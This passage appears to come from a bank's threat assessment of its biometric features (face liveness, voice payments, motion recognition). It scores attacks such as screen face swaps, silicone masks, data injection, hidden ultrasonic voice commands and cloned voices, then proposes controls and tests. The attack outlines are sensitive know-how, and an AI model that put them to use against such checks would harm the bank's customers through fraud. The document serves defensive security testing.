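The score for the screen assumes that a proficient attacker needs under a week to set up the face swap (3 + 2) and under an hour to repeat it (0 + 2). Making the mask takes an expert up to 25 days and requires specialised equipment and photographs from several angles (6 + 5 + 2 + 4). Using it again requires some skill and the mask itself (2 + 4). Making a mask of a new victim would take much more effort than reusing one, and the draft doesn't make clear whether "repeating" an attack means against the same victim or a new one.

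Attestation is the bank's most expensive control, but it addresses only the attack that scores 16. The face swap on a screen scores 7 and works with an unmodified phone, which passes attestation. A random challenge doesn't help much either, because the impostor can respond to it live. The bank should therefore have its liveness check tested against screens before paying for a long injection test.

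Even a good result leaves some risk. If the true acceptance rate were just under NIST's limit of 7%, an impostor would have a chance of up to 13.5% (1 − 0.93²) of being accepted at least once in two independent attempts, and up to 52% in ten. The limit of two attempts has to apply to the identity document and the phone as well as to the account application, or the impostor can get more attempts by starting a new application.

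The phone runs the face check to give the customer a quick answer, but the server repeats it on the same picture before the bank opens an account. Sending the picture to the server reduces the customer's privacy somewhat, which the bank accepts because its losses from a false account could be large. Testers can check this control by changing the phone's result from "failed" to "passed" and confirming that the server still refuses.

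The bank should also have the laboratory test its video analysis in a special version of the app with attestation switched off. Otherwise, attestation might stop false videos from ever reaching the analysis. Testers should then confirm that, in the normal version, the server refuses a modified phone even if a genuine customer is in front of its camera.

#### Voice payments

| | Ultrasonic command near the customer | Cloned voice played to the fraudster's phone | Cloned voice supplied as a file |
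|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone near the customer | Fraudster with the customer's login | Fraudster with the customer's login |
| Entry point | Signal injection | Presentation attack | Data injection |
| Consequence | A payment that the customer did not order | Repeated payments from the customer's account | Repeated payments from the customer's account |
| Score | 13 + 6 = 19 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
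| Control | Confirmation by touch on the unlocked phone | No voice payments on a new phone until the customer approves it with a security key or at a branch | The same approval, plus attestation |
| Owner | Head of payments | Head of account security | Head of account security |
| Test | Commands played with nobody touching the screen | Login from a new phone, with clones of 20 volunteers | Login from a modified phone; injection test that includes voice |
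| Remaining risk | A customer who confirms without reading | A fraudster who also has the security key | A fraudster who also has the key and a phone that passes attestation |

The ultrasonic attack gets 6 for up to 25 days of work, 5 for an expert and 2 for specialised equipment. Repeating it gets 2 for a proficient attacker and 4 for equipment. The cloned voice gets only 1 for under a day of work and 2 for proficiency, because the draft counts voice recordings as easy to obtain and a layperson can play the audio. The file gets the same marks as the saved video in the earlier calculation.

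A score of 3 is cause for alarm if the fraudster already has the login. But the score doesn't include the effort of stealing the login, so the bank should record that separately.

The two attackers need different controls even though both use a false voice. Requiring the customer to confirm by touch protects against a hidden command sent to their phone, but not against a fraudster using their login on another phone. Requiring approval for new phones stops the fraudster, but the hidden command still works because it goes to a phone the customer has already approved.

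Testers can check the confirmation screen without ultrasonic equipment, because it has to work however a command reaches the model. They can speak commands aloud or play recordings, without touching the screen, and check that the server never makes a payment. They should include commands that turn down the volume, say "yes" or ask to change the confirmation setting. A single payment without a touch is enough to show that the control has failed.

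The tests with cloned voices measure how much protection the speaker check adds if the fraudster gets past the approval step. The bank should report the results separately for each voice-cloning program, and use voices from 20 people rather than 20 sentences from one person. If most of the clones get through, the bank can keep the speaker check as a convenience, for example to tell two members of a household apart, but shouldn't count it as a control.

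#### Recognising the customer by movement

| | Thief imitates the customer's handling | Copied motion readings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Thief with the unlocked phone | Fraudster with the customer's login and their own phone |
| Entry point | Presentation attack | Data injection |
| Consequence | Payments under $50 without a passcode | Payments under $50 without a passcode, from anywhere |
| Score | 6 + 0 = 6 | 12 + 9 = 21 |
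| Control | The motion score can trigger a passcode request but never replace one | The same rule, plus attestation and approval of new phones |
| Owner | Head of payments | Head of payments |
| Test | Volunteers imitate one another after watching a video | Scripted readings on a test phone |
| Remaining risk | A thief who has seen the customer enter the passcode | A fraudster who also has the passcode and an approved phone |

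The thief's score assumes that watching the customer takes up to three days (2) and that getting access to the customer's movements is moderately difficult (4). The fraudster needs up to a week, an expert and a recording of the customer's motion (3 + 5 + 4). For the next victim, the fraudster needs up to a day, some proficiency and another recording (3 + 2 + 4). The published experiments on phone motion sensors didn't try to imitate a particular person, so almost no evidence supports either score, and the bank should treat both as guesses.

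It can avoid depending on them by changing the feature. In the original plan, an attacker who falsified the motion score didn't need the passcode. Under the new rule, the app always asks for the passcode in the usual places, and if the user moves in an unfamiliar way, it asks again or blocks the payment. An attacker who falsifies the motion perfectly then gains no more than if the feature didn't exist.

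Customers lose the convenience they were promised. If the model wrongly flags 2% of genuine sessions, about 200 in every 10,000 will also bring up the passcode screen. That is a nuisance, but much less serious than turning away 200 new customers.

To test this feature, the team needs to give the app the same movements many times. A person repeats a movement slightly differently each time, so a changed score might come from the person or from the latest version of the model. PriviSense, a research tool for Android, removes this variation by supplying scripted sensor readings to an unmodified app on a modified test phone.

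The tests should include a customer's recorded movements, another person's movements, a phone lying still, and readings that stop halfway through. Even a perfect motion score must not remove the passcode request, and missing readings must not count as normal ones. Because PriviSense needs a modified phone, the normal version of the app should fail attestation on it. The team therefore needs a test version of the app for the scripts, and a separate test to confirm that the server refuses the modified phone when it runs the normal version.

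Running one recording 42 times will usually produce the same answer each time, so the team should count those runs as one observation when estimating error rates. Scripts are excellent for checking that an update hasn't broken a rule, but the team needs recordings from many people to measure how often the model confuses two people.

#### Deciding what to fix, and when to test again

The scores alone would put the cloned voice first, at 3, and the silicone mask last, at 23. The bank also has to consider how much an attack would cost it and whether the control is already in place. Approval of new phones protects two of the three features and needs no new AI model, so it should come first. Testing the face check against screens should come next, because a false account can cost the bank much more than a $50 payment. The motion rule needs a small code change and should be in place before the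 feature launches.

Each remaining risk needs a named person with the authority to accept the loss. For the silicone mask, the bank might limit a new account to $1,000 of transfers in the first month. An impostor would then be unlikely to recover the cost of the mask, although it would be no easier to detect.

The bank should repeat the relevant tests when it changes a model, a threshold or a biometric software kit, when it supports a new phone, and when a new attack tool appears. A new tool can lower an attack's score even if the bank's app hasn't changed. For example, the injected face swap scores 16 as long as an expert needs 20 days to build it. If someone sells a cheap phone ready-made for the attack, a layperson might set it up in an afternoon and repeat the attack in ten minutes, and the score would fall to 1.
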